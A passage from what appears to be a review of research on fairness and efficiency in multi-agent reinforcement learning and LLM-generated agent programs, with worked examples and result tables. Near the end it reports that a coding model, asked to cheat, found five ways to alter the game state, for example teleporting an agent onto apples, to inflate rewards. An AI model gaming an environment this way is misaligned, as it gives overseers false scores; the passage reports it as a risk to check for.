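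Kim and Sycara prove that when one agent makes a small enough update while the others stay fixed, neither its own return nor the group's average falls. An agent's return can still fall when its neighbours update, because those updates are based only on the neighbours' own returns and the average. A second theorem shows that the gap between each agent's return and the average shrinks to zero if conflicts keep arising while a gap remains. They acknowledge that this condition may fail in practice.

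The second proof also assumes that the adjusted step never becomes too short, which is false when the gradients point in opposite directions. In the earlier example of the good and poor cleaners, A gains by cleaning less and the group gains by A cleaning more, so no step is left once the method removes the conflict. If A starts out cleaning all the time, it will keep doing so and earn nothing. The method can find a fairer outcome only when this doesn't lower the group's total. Agents that start with random behaviour are far inside the Pareto frontier, so they have more room to improve and may reach an equal outcome along the way.

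One of the test games, Unfair Coins, has a large built-in trade-off. A green agent and a red agent each earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's earnings by 2. Fifteen out of every 16 coins are green. If both agents take only their own colour, they earn 15 and 1 for every 16 coins. Each green coin that goes to the red agent instead gives it 1 and leaves the green agent 3 worse off, so they earn the same amount, 4.5 each, when the red agent takes 3.5 green coins. If the agents still collect the same number of coins, their total earnings fall by 44 per cent, from 16 to 9.

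Kim and Sycara also used versions of Cleanup and Harvest with four agents, two of which always started in a better position for eating. They ran each method four times. The table gives the equality index with 2N.

| Agents trained on | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group's average reward | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Fixed mixture of the two | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
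| Mixture with conflicts removed | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Unfair Coins, the full method gave the two agents almost equal returns, and gave the worse-off agent more than any other method did. In Cleanup, its total return was about the same as the group baseline's, but under the baseline one agent ate most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. In Harvest, its total return was higher than the baseline's.

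Most of the gain in equality in Unfair Coins and Cleanup came from mixing the two objectives, which needs no adjustment for conflicts. The adjustment mattered more in Harvest. The mixture put 50 per cent of the weight on the group's reward in Unfair Coins, 70 per cent in Cleanup and 80 per cent in Harvest.

### A limit on unequal rewards

A designer can also maximise total welfare subject to a limit on inequality. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) does this with a measure of inequality that ignores small differences. The paper's target, which it calls equity, is near-equality because it makes no allowance for need or contribution.

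The measure starts from a tolerance band around the average reward. Suppose four agents earn 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the tolerance is 20 per cent. The average is 5, so the band runs from 4 to 6. Each agent's excess is its distance outside the band, so the excesses are 2, 0, 0 and 3. The score is the smallest amount of excess that must move between agents to make all the excesses equal, which is 2.5 here.

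During training, a penalty on the score rises while the average score is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the agents stay within the limit, the penalty drops to zero and they train only on the group's total. The penalty can also target the agents outside the band, which is why Nguyen and colleagues call their approach identity-aware.

The score has a serious flaw, because it is zero whenever all the excesses are equal, even if they are large. With only two agents, it is always zero. If four agents earn 0, 0, 10 and 10, each is 4 outside the band and the score is 0. Moving 1 from a rich agent to a poor one gives 1, 0, 9 and 10, and the score rises to 1. This contradicts the paper's proposition that such a transfer never raises the score. Counting only the agents above the band would fix the flaw. As with the equality index, averaging the score over episodes hides whether agents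 take turns or the same one always loses.

Nguyen and colleagues added the limit to several existing methods and tested them on the game in which four agents share one resource. COMA and WQMIX are standard methods for training a team on a shared reward, and SOTO already includes a fairness objective. The arrows show the change after adding the limit.

| Method | Time resource is in use | Worst-off agent's share of time | Inequality score |
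|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 98% → 95% | 0% → 3% | 17.6 → 10.5 |
| SOTO (two versions before) | 98–99% → 99% | 0% → 0% | 21.2–22.9 → 17.9 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 93% → 94% | 3% → 5% | 10.9 → 7.4 |
| WQMIX | 35% → 78% | 6% → 3% | 0.05 → 9.1 |

In the first three rows, efficiency fell little or not at all, but the worst-off agent also gained little or nothing. An equal division of a fully used resource would give each agent 25 per cent. With COMA, the worst-off agent got 3 per cent after the change, no more than it got when all four agents acted at random. With WQMIX, use of the resource more than doubled, but inequality rose and the worst-off agent's share halved, so this isn't an example of a fairness limit working as intended.

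The Fair-Efficient Network also did much worse here than in Jiang and Lu's original test of the same kind of game. Its unevenness score was 1.04, or 0.81 with the new limit, compared with 0.17 in the original test. Part of the improvement over the older method may therefore come from a weak reproduction of it.

### Dividing destinations among robots

*Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) measures the trade-off in simulated navigation. A group of agents has to reach an equal number of destinations, one agent to each, without colliding. The efficient assignment minimises the total distance travelled, while the fair one minimises the longest distance any agent travels.

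Suppose agent A is 1 kilometre from the first destination and 4 from the second, while agent B is 4 from the first and 6 from the second. The efficient assignment sends A to the first destination and B to the second, so they travel 1 and 6 kilometres, a total of 7. The fair assignment swaps their destinations, so each travels 4 kilometres, a total of 8.

Aloor and colleagues trained agents with fair assignments and an extra reward for travelling similar distances. The agents chose their destinations based on local observations. The researchers measured fairness as the average distance divided by the standard deviation, so higher values mean more equal distances. Compared with agents trained on optimally efficient assignments, the fair agents scored 21 per cent higher on fairness and 7 per cent lower on efficiency. The fairness gain is modest, equivalent to a fall of about 17 per cent in the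 relative spread of distances.

The same fair agents were 14 per cent more efficient and 5 per cent fairer than agents trained on random assignments. Fairness therefore appeared to improve efficiency in this comparison, but it reduced efficiency by 7 per cent compared with the efficient assignments. The 7 per cent loss is a better guide to the trade-off, because the efficient assignments were calculated to minimise total distance and did not depend on what the agents learned.

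### What a group baseline can show

Agents trained for the group's welfare can even earn less in total than selfish agents. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues compared several methods in Jiang and Lu's three games: the shared resource, the hunt and the factory. Selfish agents earned more in total than agents trained on the group's average reward, and more than agents trained with MAPPO, a widely used method for teams. The paper's new method lets agents choose to join a federation that pulls their policies towards a shared one. It roughly matched the selfish agents' total and beat both group baselines. This doesn't show that it comes close to the highest possible total, because selfish agents also beat those baselines and certainly don't reach that total.

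The studies in this section used baselines of very different quality:

| Study and task | Baseline | Total compared with baseline | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, February: Cleanup | MAPPO trained on the total | About three times as high | Much higher |
| Xu and colleagues, June: Cleanup | HATRPO and HAPPO trained on the total | Barely higher | Higher |
| Xu and colleagues, June: Harvest | HATRPO and HAPPO trained on the total | Slightly higher | Higher |
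| Kim and Sycara: Cleanup | Independent learners trained on the average reward | About the same | 0.44 → 0.78 |
| Kim and Sycara: Harvest | Independent learners trained on the average reward | Higher | 0.82 → 0.91 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: shared resource | COMA | 3% lower | Higher, but worst-off agent still gets 3% |
| Aloor and colleagues: navigation | Agents trained on optimally efficient assignments | 7% lower | Fairness measure up 21% |

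The largest gain was over a baseline that left most agents idle or cleaning, and the clearest loss was against calculated optimal assignments. The tasks differ too much for this pattern to prove anything alone, but we would expect it if fair objectives help agents learn while still reducing efficiency at the optimum.

A higher total under a fair objective shows that the baseline agents could have done better, since they could have used the fair agents' policies, but it doesn't show that fairness involves no loss of efficiency. In the February experiment, the highest possible total was at least 120 apples, but its exact value is unknown. If it was 160, the fair agents collected 25 per cent less than they could have. The fair objective is still the better choice for a designer with only those two training methods, because it produced more apples and a more equal division.

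Researchers could separate the two effects by continuing to train the fair agents on the total alone. These agents would already know how to clean and eat, so they would avoid much of the difficulty that held back the original baseline. If their total rose from 120 to 150 apples while equality fell, the fair outcome would have been at least 20 per cent below the highest achievable total. If the total stayed at 120 after several such attempts with different algorithms, the case that fairness did not reduce the total in that game would be much stronger.

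## What happens when agents differ in ability or reward?

When identical agents earn different amounts, it is usually because they behave differently, as when one cleans while another eats. Agents that differ in speed, or in how much an apple is worth to them, can behave identically and still earn different amounts. Penalising every gap in earnings may then punish agents that are already cooperating. It may also lead a group to close the gap by making everyone poorer.

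### Fast and slow berry pickers

In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents unequal mobility in a game called Allelopathic Harvest. One group of agents prefers red berries and the other blue. Agents can ripen bushes, change their colour, eat berries or obstruct other agents. In each group, half the agents can move every turn and the other half only every second turn.

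La Malfa and colleagues treat slowness as a sensitive attribute, a trait that should not affect what an agent earns. They borrow three criteria from research on discrimination by algorithms:

- Demographic parity requires fast and slow agents to earn the same on average.
- Conditional statistical parity requires this separately among agents that share a legitimate difference, here the preference for red or blue.
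- Counterfactual fairness requires an agent to earn the same if its sensitive attribute were reversed. The test compares episodes in which no agent is slow with matching episodes in which every agent is.

Their method, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. In its final form, the penalty for demographic parity is

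$$a\,\left|\bar G_{\text{slow}} - \bar G_{\text{fast}}\right| + b\,\left|\bar V_{\text{slow}} - \bar V_{\text{fast}}\right|$$

Ḡ is a group's average reward in the last episode, and V̄ is the average reward its members expect from now on. La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the weights a and b, each between 0 and 1. When both are zero, the method is ordinary PPO, which is the selfish baseline.

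In the 2025 preprint, the gap between fast and slow agents fell by up to 50 to 60 per cent, but the fairest policies under demographic and conditional parity also cut both groups' rewards by 44 to 57 per cent. The table shows the four fairest policies for two of the criteria. The last column is the gap divided by the share of reward that agents kept, averaged over the two groups.

| Criterion | Weights a, b | Fast agents' reward | Slow agents' reward | Gap | Gap relative to reward kept |
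|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0, 0.25 | −56% | −53% | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| | 0.5, 0.5 | −52% | −50% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| | 1, 1 | −47% | −47% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| | 0.25, 0.25 | −45% | −44% | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 1, 1 | −38% | −42% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| | 0.75, 0.5 | −33% | −39% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| | 0, 0.75 | +5% | +18% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| | 0.25, 0.75 | +1% | +5% | 0.44 | 0.43 |

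La Malfa and colleagues found it counterintuitive that the slow agents lost as much as the fast ones. They concluded that fairness required comparable sacrifices from both groups.

### Absolute and relative gaps

We would also see comparable sacrifices if inequality had hardly changed. The preprint measures an absolute gap, which halves whenever all rewards halve.

Suppose fast agents originally earned 100 and slow agents 60. Under the fairest policy for demographic parity, they would earn 44 and 28.2. The gap would shrink by 60 per cent, from 40 to 15.8, but slow agents would still earn only 64 per cent of what fast agents earn, up from 60 per cent. The equality index with 2N in the denominator would rise from 0.875 to 0.89. The policy that cut both groups' earnings by 47 per cent did not change the relative inequality between them.

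These conclusions don't depend much on the starting figures. Whatever the groups earned at first, the fairest policy raised the ratio of slow to fast rewards by a factor of 0.47/0.44, or about 7 per cent. The last column of the table also supports the conclusions. Among the demographic-parity policies, the gap stays between 0.51 and 0.55 of the reward kept, so the policies with smaller gaps mostly have smaller rewards. For conditional parity, the range is 0.32 to 0.34.

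In the counterfactual fairness test, two of the four policies raised rewards in both conditions. They rank as less fair than the other two because their absolute gaps are larger, but one of them has the smallest gap relative to reward. The other two cut slow agents' rewards by a larger percentage than fast agents', so they made relative inequality worse. The test compares all-fast episodes with all-slow ones, so it can't show how fast and slow agents would fare in the same field. La Malfa and colleagues also found that only high weights improved on ordinary PPO by this criterion.

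### Was the loss necessary?

Fast agents can always stop eating once they have as much as the slow agents. In the example above, stopping at 60 would close the gap completely and reduce the total from 160 to 120, a loss of 25 per cent. The trained agents lost about twice that share and kept most of their relative inequality. If there are equal numbers of fast and slow agents, and the slow ones earn more than a third as much as the fast ones, stopping early reduces the total by less than half. Agents that move half as often as the fast ones probably earn more than a third as much.

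Fast agents could do even better by using their spare time to ripen bushes for slow agents, so fairness probably doesn't have to halve rewards in this game.

A penalty on absolute gaps can favour such an outcome. Multiply everyone's reward by a factor s, and suppose each unit of the gap costs an agent k. A fast agent's score is then

$$100s - 40ks$$

Once k exceeds 2.5, this score rises as s falls, so the agent scores higher when everyone earns less. For a slow agent, the threshold is 1.5. Penalizing the gap as a fraction of average reward would not have this effect, because shrinking all rewards together leaves the fraction unchanged.

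Another solution is to replace the penalty with a welfare function that rises whenever any agent gains. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that gives more weight to lower rewards. In a harvesting game with regrowth, steering trained policies towards fairness raised their welfare scores without retraining. These scores combine total reward with its distribution, so higher scores don't rule out a fall in total reward.

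It is less certain that the penalty caused the halving in Allelopathic Harvest. The gap shrank most with weights of 0 and 0.25, and La Malfa and colleagues found no clear trend as either weight rose. The penalty's term for the past gap is also a fixed number by the time agents update their policies, and adding a fixed number to an objective doesn't change which policy is best. That term could therefore only work through some other part of the training procedure. Some of the differences between settings may be chance variation between training runs.

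### The final version and a simulated hospital

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title. It measures gaps between group averages instead of adding up gaps between pairs of agents, and it tests policies over shorter episodes. It also compares Fair-PPO with SOTO and the Fair-Efficient Network, and reports the Gini coefficient alongside the absolute gap.

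The main finding remained that in Allelopathic Harvest, smaller gaps generally came with lower rewards. The policies with the smallest gaps spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, while those with larger gaps ate more. According to the final abstract, Fair-PPO also did not compromise equality as measured by the Gini coefficient. This is a modest claim, since cutting every reward by the same percentage leaves that coefficient unchanged.

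An absolute gap in rewards can be misleading. Agents using the Fair-Efficient Network had the smallest gap of all, but also the lowest average rewards and the most unequal division. They ate so many berries that they exhausted the bushes later in the game, leaving so little reward that even a very unequal division produced only a small gap.

The final version also introduces HospitalSim, in which three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. In each simulated day, 300 patients arrive, some of whom move slowly and need an escort. The fairness penalty applies to the gap between these patients and the others, not to the learning agents' own rewards.

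| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in patients' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, weights 0.25 and 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, weights 0.5 and 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

One Fair-PPO policy reduced the gap by 3 per cent while treating almost as many patients. The fairest policy reduced it by 22 per cent but treated 35 per cent fewer patients. That loss is hard to interpret because the ordinary PPO baselines in the two companion tests differ by more than the loss that seems to come from fairness. In the test of conditional parity, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients per day.

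In the companion test, the Fair-PPO policies treated about as many patients as the baseline. The best policy reduced the gap among low-priority patients from 8.10 to 7.44 and among high-priority patients from 5.32 to 5.19, but the gap among medium-priority patients rose slightly.

Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline, sending 56 per cent of patients to the wrong ward. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients, and its gap was only a third larger. A hospital choosing between these methods would have to decide whether a smaller absolute gap justifies leaving another 171 patients untreated each day.

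### One policy for a whole team

In an earlier study, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) linked the skill of a whole team to how much efficiency it loses when it is made fairer. They trained three identical pursuers, which shared the reward for each capture, to catch an evader. The pursuers learned to specialise, with two herding the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures.

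Grupen and colleagues call this unfair, although every pursuer received the same reward. Their measure is based on who makes the capture. It is zero when captures are statistically independent of a pursuer's identity, as when each of the three pursuers makes a third of them.

Their solution was to give all three pursuers the same policy. If two pursuers swap positions, they also swap actions, a property called equivariance. Because the pursuers are identical and equally likely to start in any position, each is equally likely to make the capture. A softer version lets the policies differ but penalises pursuers for choosing different headings. The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between their headings, so it is 0 for the same heading, 0.5 for headings 60 degrees apart and 2 for opposite headings.

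How much fairness reduced efficiency depended on the pursuers' speed, which stood for skill. With the softer penalty, fairness barely reduced efficiency until the pursuers slowed to about 80 per cent of the evader's speed. Below that, strong penalties sharply reduced the number of captures. Fast pursuers can catch the evader without much coordination, while slow ones have to divide the work between herding and catching.

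This doesn't prove that fairness necessarily makes weak teams less effective. Identical pursuers could take turns as the catcher, or give the role to whoever starts in the best position. Either arrangement could spread captures evenly while keeping the roles, but a penalty on different headings discourages the roles themselves. The fairness measure also improves when a team fails, as Grupen and colleagues acknowledge, because pursuers that all catch nothing have equal outcomes. Since the proof of fairness requires identical agents, the method doesn't help teams that mix fast and slow members.

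### When equal rewards require defection

Comparing raw rewards could lower everyone's earnings in Allelopathic Harvest, and Demir and colleagues found that it can also encourage agents to attack each other. They built unequal versions of Coins and Harvest in which a high-reward agent earns 1.5 per item and a low-reward agent earns 0.5.

In Coins, as in the Unfair Coins game described earlier, an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour reduces the other's earnings. In Coins, the high-reward agent loses 3 each time the other agent takes one of its coins, and the low-reward agent loses 1. When both take every coin they can, the gains and losses cancel out, and selfish agents did average a return of about zero. If both take only their own colour, they earn 1.5 and 0.5 for every pair of coins, a total of 2.

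That is the highest possible total, but the agents' rewards are unequal. Equalising them in this game requires one agent to defect. The total falls least if the low-reward agent takes a fifth of the other's coins. Each agent then earns 0.6 per pair of coins, and the total falls by 40 per cent.

The unequal Harvest had five agents of each type. Demir and colleagues tested the inequity-aversion penalty described earlier, with a weight of 3 for earning less than others and 0.05 for earning more. If all ten agents eat at the same rate, with smoothed rewards of 3 for high-reward agents and 1 for low-reward ones, each low-reward agent receives a penalty of about 3.3 per step, although an apple is worth only 0.5 to it.

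Low-reward agents trained this way stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples, so the result was neither fair nor cooperative. Demir and colleagues attribute this behavior to the size of the penalty.

Social value orientation, which targets an equal split, failed differently. Both types of agent used their beams equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were aiming at them, since removing a higher-reward rival narrows the reward gap.

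### Comparing each agent with its own range

Demir and colleagues explain their correction with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The table gives years in prison, with the first prisoner's sentence first.

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
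| First prisoner defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

If both cooperate, the gap is five years. If the second prisoner defects instead, it serves one year less and the gap shrinks to two years. A penalty on the raw gap therefore gives the second prisoner another reason to defect.

The correction places each sentence within that prisoner's own range, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{worst reward}}{\text{best reward} - \text{worst reward}}$$

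If years in prison count as negative rewards, the second prisoner's six years become a score of (−6 + 8)/(−5 + 8) = 0.67. The first prisoner's single year becomes (−1 + 3)/(0 + 3), which is also 0.67, so mutual cooperation no longer leaves a gap between their scores. If only the second prisoner defects, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, and the second incurs the guilt penalty. A guilt weight above 1 outweighs the year saved by defecting.

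In games with many steps, agents use the highest and lowest smoothed rewards they have had so far. Agents with an advantage also get a larger weight on the fairness term, for example 6 instead of 4 in the inequity-averse version of Harvest. Agents observe the scores of those they can see and pass on their latest estimates of the rest, so they no longer need to know everyone's rewards.

The corrected methods led to more cooperation than the originals in both games. In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity-averse agents learned to collect only their own colour, which gives the highest total reward. In Harvest, returns rose, apples lasted longer, and low-reward agents no longer singled out high-reward ones. The corrections also helped when agents had equal rewards but different abilities, such as when some had a wider beam.

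These gains are relative to selfish agents and to agents that compare raw rewards. Demir and colleagues did not train a group baseline. They also introduced all three changes together and set the extra weights by hand for each game, so it is unclear how much normalisation alone contributed.

### When does an unequal result count as fair?

After the correction, the high-reward agent in Coins earns three times as much as the low-reward one, and the equality index is 0.75. An obvious objection is that the method has only stopped counting the inequality, without making the agents' rewards fair.

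The objection is weak if the agents have no claim to have the difference corrected. Both agents cooperate fully, and making their rewards equal would waste 40 per cent of the total. The objection is much stronger for the slow berry pickers. If slow agents can earn at most 60 and fast agents at most 100, and each earns its maximum, the gap is zero by Demir and colleagues' measure but 40 by demographic parity.

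A designer choosing between the two standards has to decide which differences between agents should affect rewards, and can't decide this from the rewards alone. Conditional parity at least makes the choice explicit, because the designer must list the differences that may count, such as a preference for red berries, separately from those that may not, such as slowness.

Demir and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it with taxes. The comparison fits the larger weights for advantaged agents better than it fits normalisation, because a progressive tax narrows the gap in incomes, while normalisation allows any gap that matches the agents' ranges.

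Measuring the range from experience can also underestimate how much an agent could earn. Suppose rivals keep driving an agent away from the apples, so that its smoothed reward never exceeds 1, although it could reach 5 in a cooperative group. When its reward is 1, the method treats it as doing as well as it can, because 1 is the top of its observed range. A designer could instead measure what each type of agent earns when everyone cooperates. Demir and colleagues already ran trials with enforced cooperation to check that their games were still social dilemmas, and similar trials could provide a fairer range.

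## Can language models reach outcomes that are both fair and efficient?

Trained agents need many episodes to find a way of dividing the work, and they often settle on one that leaves the same agent cleaning the river. A language model can instead write a cleaning rota directly as a computer program. Some experiments use one model to write a program that every agent runs, while others give each agent its own model to choose its actions. The best programs have produced almost equal rewards across agents with little or no loss in total reward, but groups of separate models often fail to maintain the resource they share.

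### Writing, testing and revising a program

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had a language model repeatedly improve a program that controls agents in a game. The model reads a description of the game and writes a Python function. Given the current state of the game and an agent's number, the function returns that agent's next action. Software checks the code for forbidden operations and runs it for 50 steps to catch errors. Ten agents then play several full episodes, all using the same function. The model receives its code and the results, and writes a better version. It does this three times.

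The agents share a program but don't have to behave alike, because the program can send agent 3 to the river and agent 7 to the orchard. It also has access to the whole map, including the position of every agent, apple and piece of waste.

Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. Some runs gave the model only the average reward per agent. Others added scores for total reward, equality, peace (how many agents remain in play) and sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect their rewards). In both cases, Gallego instructed the model to maximise the reward per agent.

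| Game and model | Total per step: reward only | With extra scores | Equality: reward only | With extra scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The extra scores never lowered the total, and in Cleanup they raised it. Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward in Cleanup can have two opposite causes. Apples stop growing if too few agents clean, and the group loses reward to unneeded cleaning if too many do. These scores help distinguish the two cases, because low sustainability points to too few cleaners and low equality to too many. With the extra scores, the model wrote programs that sent more agents to the river as waste built up, whereas without them it wrote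 fixed rules that let only four of the ten agents clean.

This doesn't show that attention to fairness raised the total, because the improvement could have come from the sustainability score alone. The score for the total added no information, since it is the average reward multiplied by a constant. Results also varied a lot. Gemini's Cleanup totals ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward only and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the extra scores.

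### A coding agent with two different goals

In the May paper on cooperative pipelines, Gallego used a second model, the coding agent Claude Opus 4.6, to control the loop. The agent can rewrite the instructions for the program-writing model, change the feedback, add ready-made functions and alter the number of revisions. It keeps a change only if the resulting programs score higher on a chosen goal.

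The goal was either the total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent. The runs that aimed at the total therefore serve as a group baseline for the runs that aimed at maximin. These were the average results in Cleanup with ten agents:

| Program-writing model | Goal | Total per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maximin | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
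| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximin | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, the maximin goal lowered the total by about 1 per cent. Agents earned an average of 316 over the episode, compared with 320 under the other goal, and the worst-off agent earned 290 instead of losing 211. With Sonnet, the maximin goal lowered the total by 18 per cent.

The loss with Gemini is too small to distinguish from zero, because each average covers only two runs and the scores overlap. Judging from the averages and maxima that Gallego reports, the runs aimed at the total scored about 3.15 and 3.25, and the maximin runs scored about 3.13 and 3.19. The worst-off agent's rewards varied even more. In one case, the same setup gave that agent 295 with one set of random starting conditions and 100 with another, so the coding agent raised the number of test episodes from 5 to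 12.

### Fixed cleaners and a rota

The code shows how the two goals led to such different divisions. Gemini's best program for maximising the total numbers the agents from 0 to 9 and assigns cleaners according to how much of the river is polluted. Agents 0 and 1 clean when pollution is at or below 5 per cent, agent 2 joins them between 5 and 15 per cent, and everyone cleans above 35 per cent. Agents 0 and 1 therefore never pick apples, and they lose 1 point for every shot of the cleaning beam. The worst-off agent in this program's episodes ended with a score of −182.

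Gemini's best maximin program gives each agent a role that changes every 50 steps:

$$\text{role} = \left(\text{agent number} + \left\lfloor \frac{\text{step}}{50} \right\rfloor\right) \bmod 10$$

The brackets round down, and "mod 10" keeps the remainder after division by 10. At any time, the three agents in roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, while the other seven each pick apples in a separate strip of the orchard. Agent 0, for example, starts in role 0 and picks apples for 50 steps. It cleans during steps 50–99, 200–249 and 400–449, then starts its cycle again at step 500. A 1,000-step episode contains two full cycles, so every agent has 300 steps of cleaning duty.

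Identical agents can take turns cleaning without lowering the total if switching takes no time, but here each agent walks to the river six times per episode. The small fall in the total suggests either that these walks take little time or that the programs with fixed cleaners are also inefficient. The second is quite possible, because a search for the highest total may not find it. One of the March results with Gemini was 3.49 in a ten-agent Cleanup game. If the two versions of the game are comparable and that score wasn't luck, the fair programs fell about 9 per cent short of what was possible.

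Sonnet's 18 per cent loss averages two very different solutions. In one maximin run, it wrote a rota with two cleaners at a time, which achieved a total of 2.93 and gave the worst-off agent 154. In the other, all ten agents cleaned together when waste passed 22 per cent and returned to the orchard when it fell below 8 per cent, which gave the worst-off agent 200. Because the two runs averaged 2.57, the total for joint cleaning must have been about 2.2.

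Compared with the runs in which Sonnet aimed for the highest total, the rota reduced the group's total by 6 per cent and joint cleaning reduced it by about 29 per cent. Joint cleaning probably lost more because nobody picks apples while everyone is at the river. It was the better program by the maximin rule, since it gave the worst-off agent 46 more than the rota did, although the group earned about 700 less per episode. Much of the loss from pursuing fairness with Sonnet therefore depended on how the program shared the work.

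The coding agent's instructions explained maximin and listed general ideas for improving programs, but didn't mention rotation. The agent still introduced a way of sharing the cleaning in all four maximin runs, and in none of the four runs aimed at maximizing the total. Gemini and Sonnet deserve less credit for the rotas, because in those runs the coding agent had given them an explicit rotation template and warned them never to assign permanent cleaners.

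### Equality as a by-product in Gathering

Gallego ran no maximin experiments in Gathering because maximising the total reward already produced nearly equal rewards. With four agents, Gemini's programs earned a total reward of 2.49 per step with an equality score of 0.98, and Sonnet's earned 2.52 with a score of 0.96. With either model, the worst-off agent earned more than 90 per cent of the average reward.

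These programs divide the map into territories by assigning each apple to the agent that can reach it soonest. An agent with nothing to pick waits beside the apple that will grow back next. Gathering has no unrewarded chore like cleaning, so an efficient plan doesn't require one agent to end up with less than the others. Gallego concludes that fairness needs a deliberate mechanism when only some agents carry the burden of cooperation, and arises without one when all face the same situation. Two games are weak evidence for a general rule. If some territories had far more apples than others, the efficient plan might well be unequal.

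### A failed search and a weaker model

GEPA, not the coding agent, produced the Cleanup run mentioned earlier, in which all ten agents cleaned, nobody ate, and the equality score was perfect. GEPA is an existing method that Gallego used for comparison, and it improves only the written instructions. In that run, Sonnet wrote the programs and the goal was maximin. In the other run with the same settings, the total was 1.60 and the worst-off agent earned 6.

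The all-cleaning run was a failure by the maximin measure, but the search found nothing better. A search that optimized the equality index would have had nothing left to improve.

Gallego also tried a much smaller program-writing model, Gemma 4 26B, with one run per goal. Aiming at the total gave 0.87 per step, and the worst-off agent lost 371. Aiming at maximin gave 1.71, and the worst-off agent earned 137. The fair goal nearly doubled the total, perhaps because it led the coding agent to use rotas and assigned apples, which are easy for a weak model to copy. Gallego suggests that fairness may be the better target for models below some level of ability. However, this is another case where the fair goal was compared with a poor result from aiming at the total, since larger models reached 3.2.

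### What a shared program leaves out

The agents in these experiments run a shared program, so none can refuse its turn to clean. An agent that could refuse would avoid up to 300 in cleaning penalties and could eat apples in the meantime. The results therefore show that a language model can write a fair and efficient schedule, but not that self-interested agents would follow it.

The schedule also relies on full information and identical agents. If agent 7 cleaned half as well as the others, equal turns would reduce efficiency. Gallego lists further limits, including that only one model served as the coding agent and that the mechanisms may not carry over from small grids to more realistic settings.

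A different risk is that a program that can read the full state of the game may also be able to change it. In the March paper, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat, and it found five ways. One was to move an agent directly onto the apples, which raised that agent's reward from 104 to 1,000. Such attacks could also improve the measured social scores. Gallego inspected the final results of the May runs and found no cheating, but high scores for both the total and equality don't prove that a plan is good until somebody has read the code.

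### Separate models in a prisoner's dilemma

When each agent has its own model, agents can again gain by exploiting others. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In each round, each model receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives no penalty and the other receives a penalty of 10.

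The main experiment used five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. The analysis of fairness added Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for a total of 12,000 pairs. Han and colleagues played the game in five languages and multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which shouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about the penalties. For their measure of fairness they converted penalties into rewards between 0 and 1 per round. On that scale, some possible games look like this:

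| Ten rounds of | Rewards | Total | Equality index (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | (4, 4) | 8 | 1 |
| One agent exploiting the other | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Exploitation for five rounds, then mutual cooperation | (9, 4) | 13 | 0.81 |
| Mutual cooperation | (8, 8) | 16 | 1 |

In the table, the two players' payoffs are equal when their total is at its lowest or highest, and less equal in between. Han and colleagues found this V shape in their data. Pairs that mostly defected had equal but low payoffs, pairs that mostly cooperated had equal and high payoffs, and inequality was concentrated among the pairs in the middle. In 31.9 per cent of pairs, both players received the same payoff.

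Both agents get the same reward when they make the same choice, so their rewards can differ only in rounds where one exploits the other. Over ten rounds, the gap between their total rewards equals the difference in how many times each exploited the other. If each did so five times, they would finish equal, at (5, 5). Han and colleagues therefore interpret inequality in this game as a failure of coordination, not as evidence of the models' standard of fairness.

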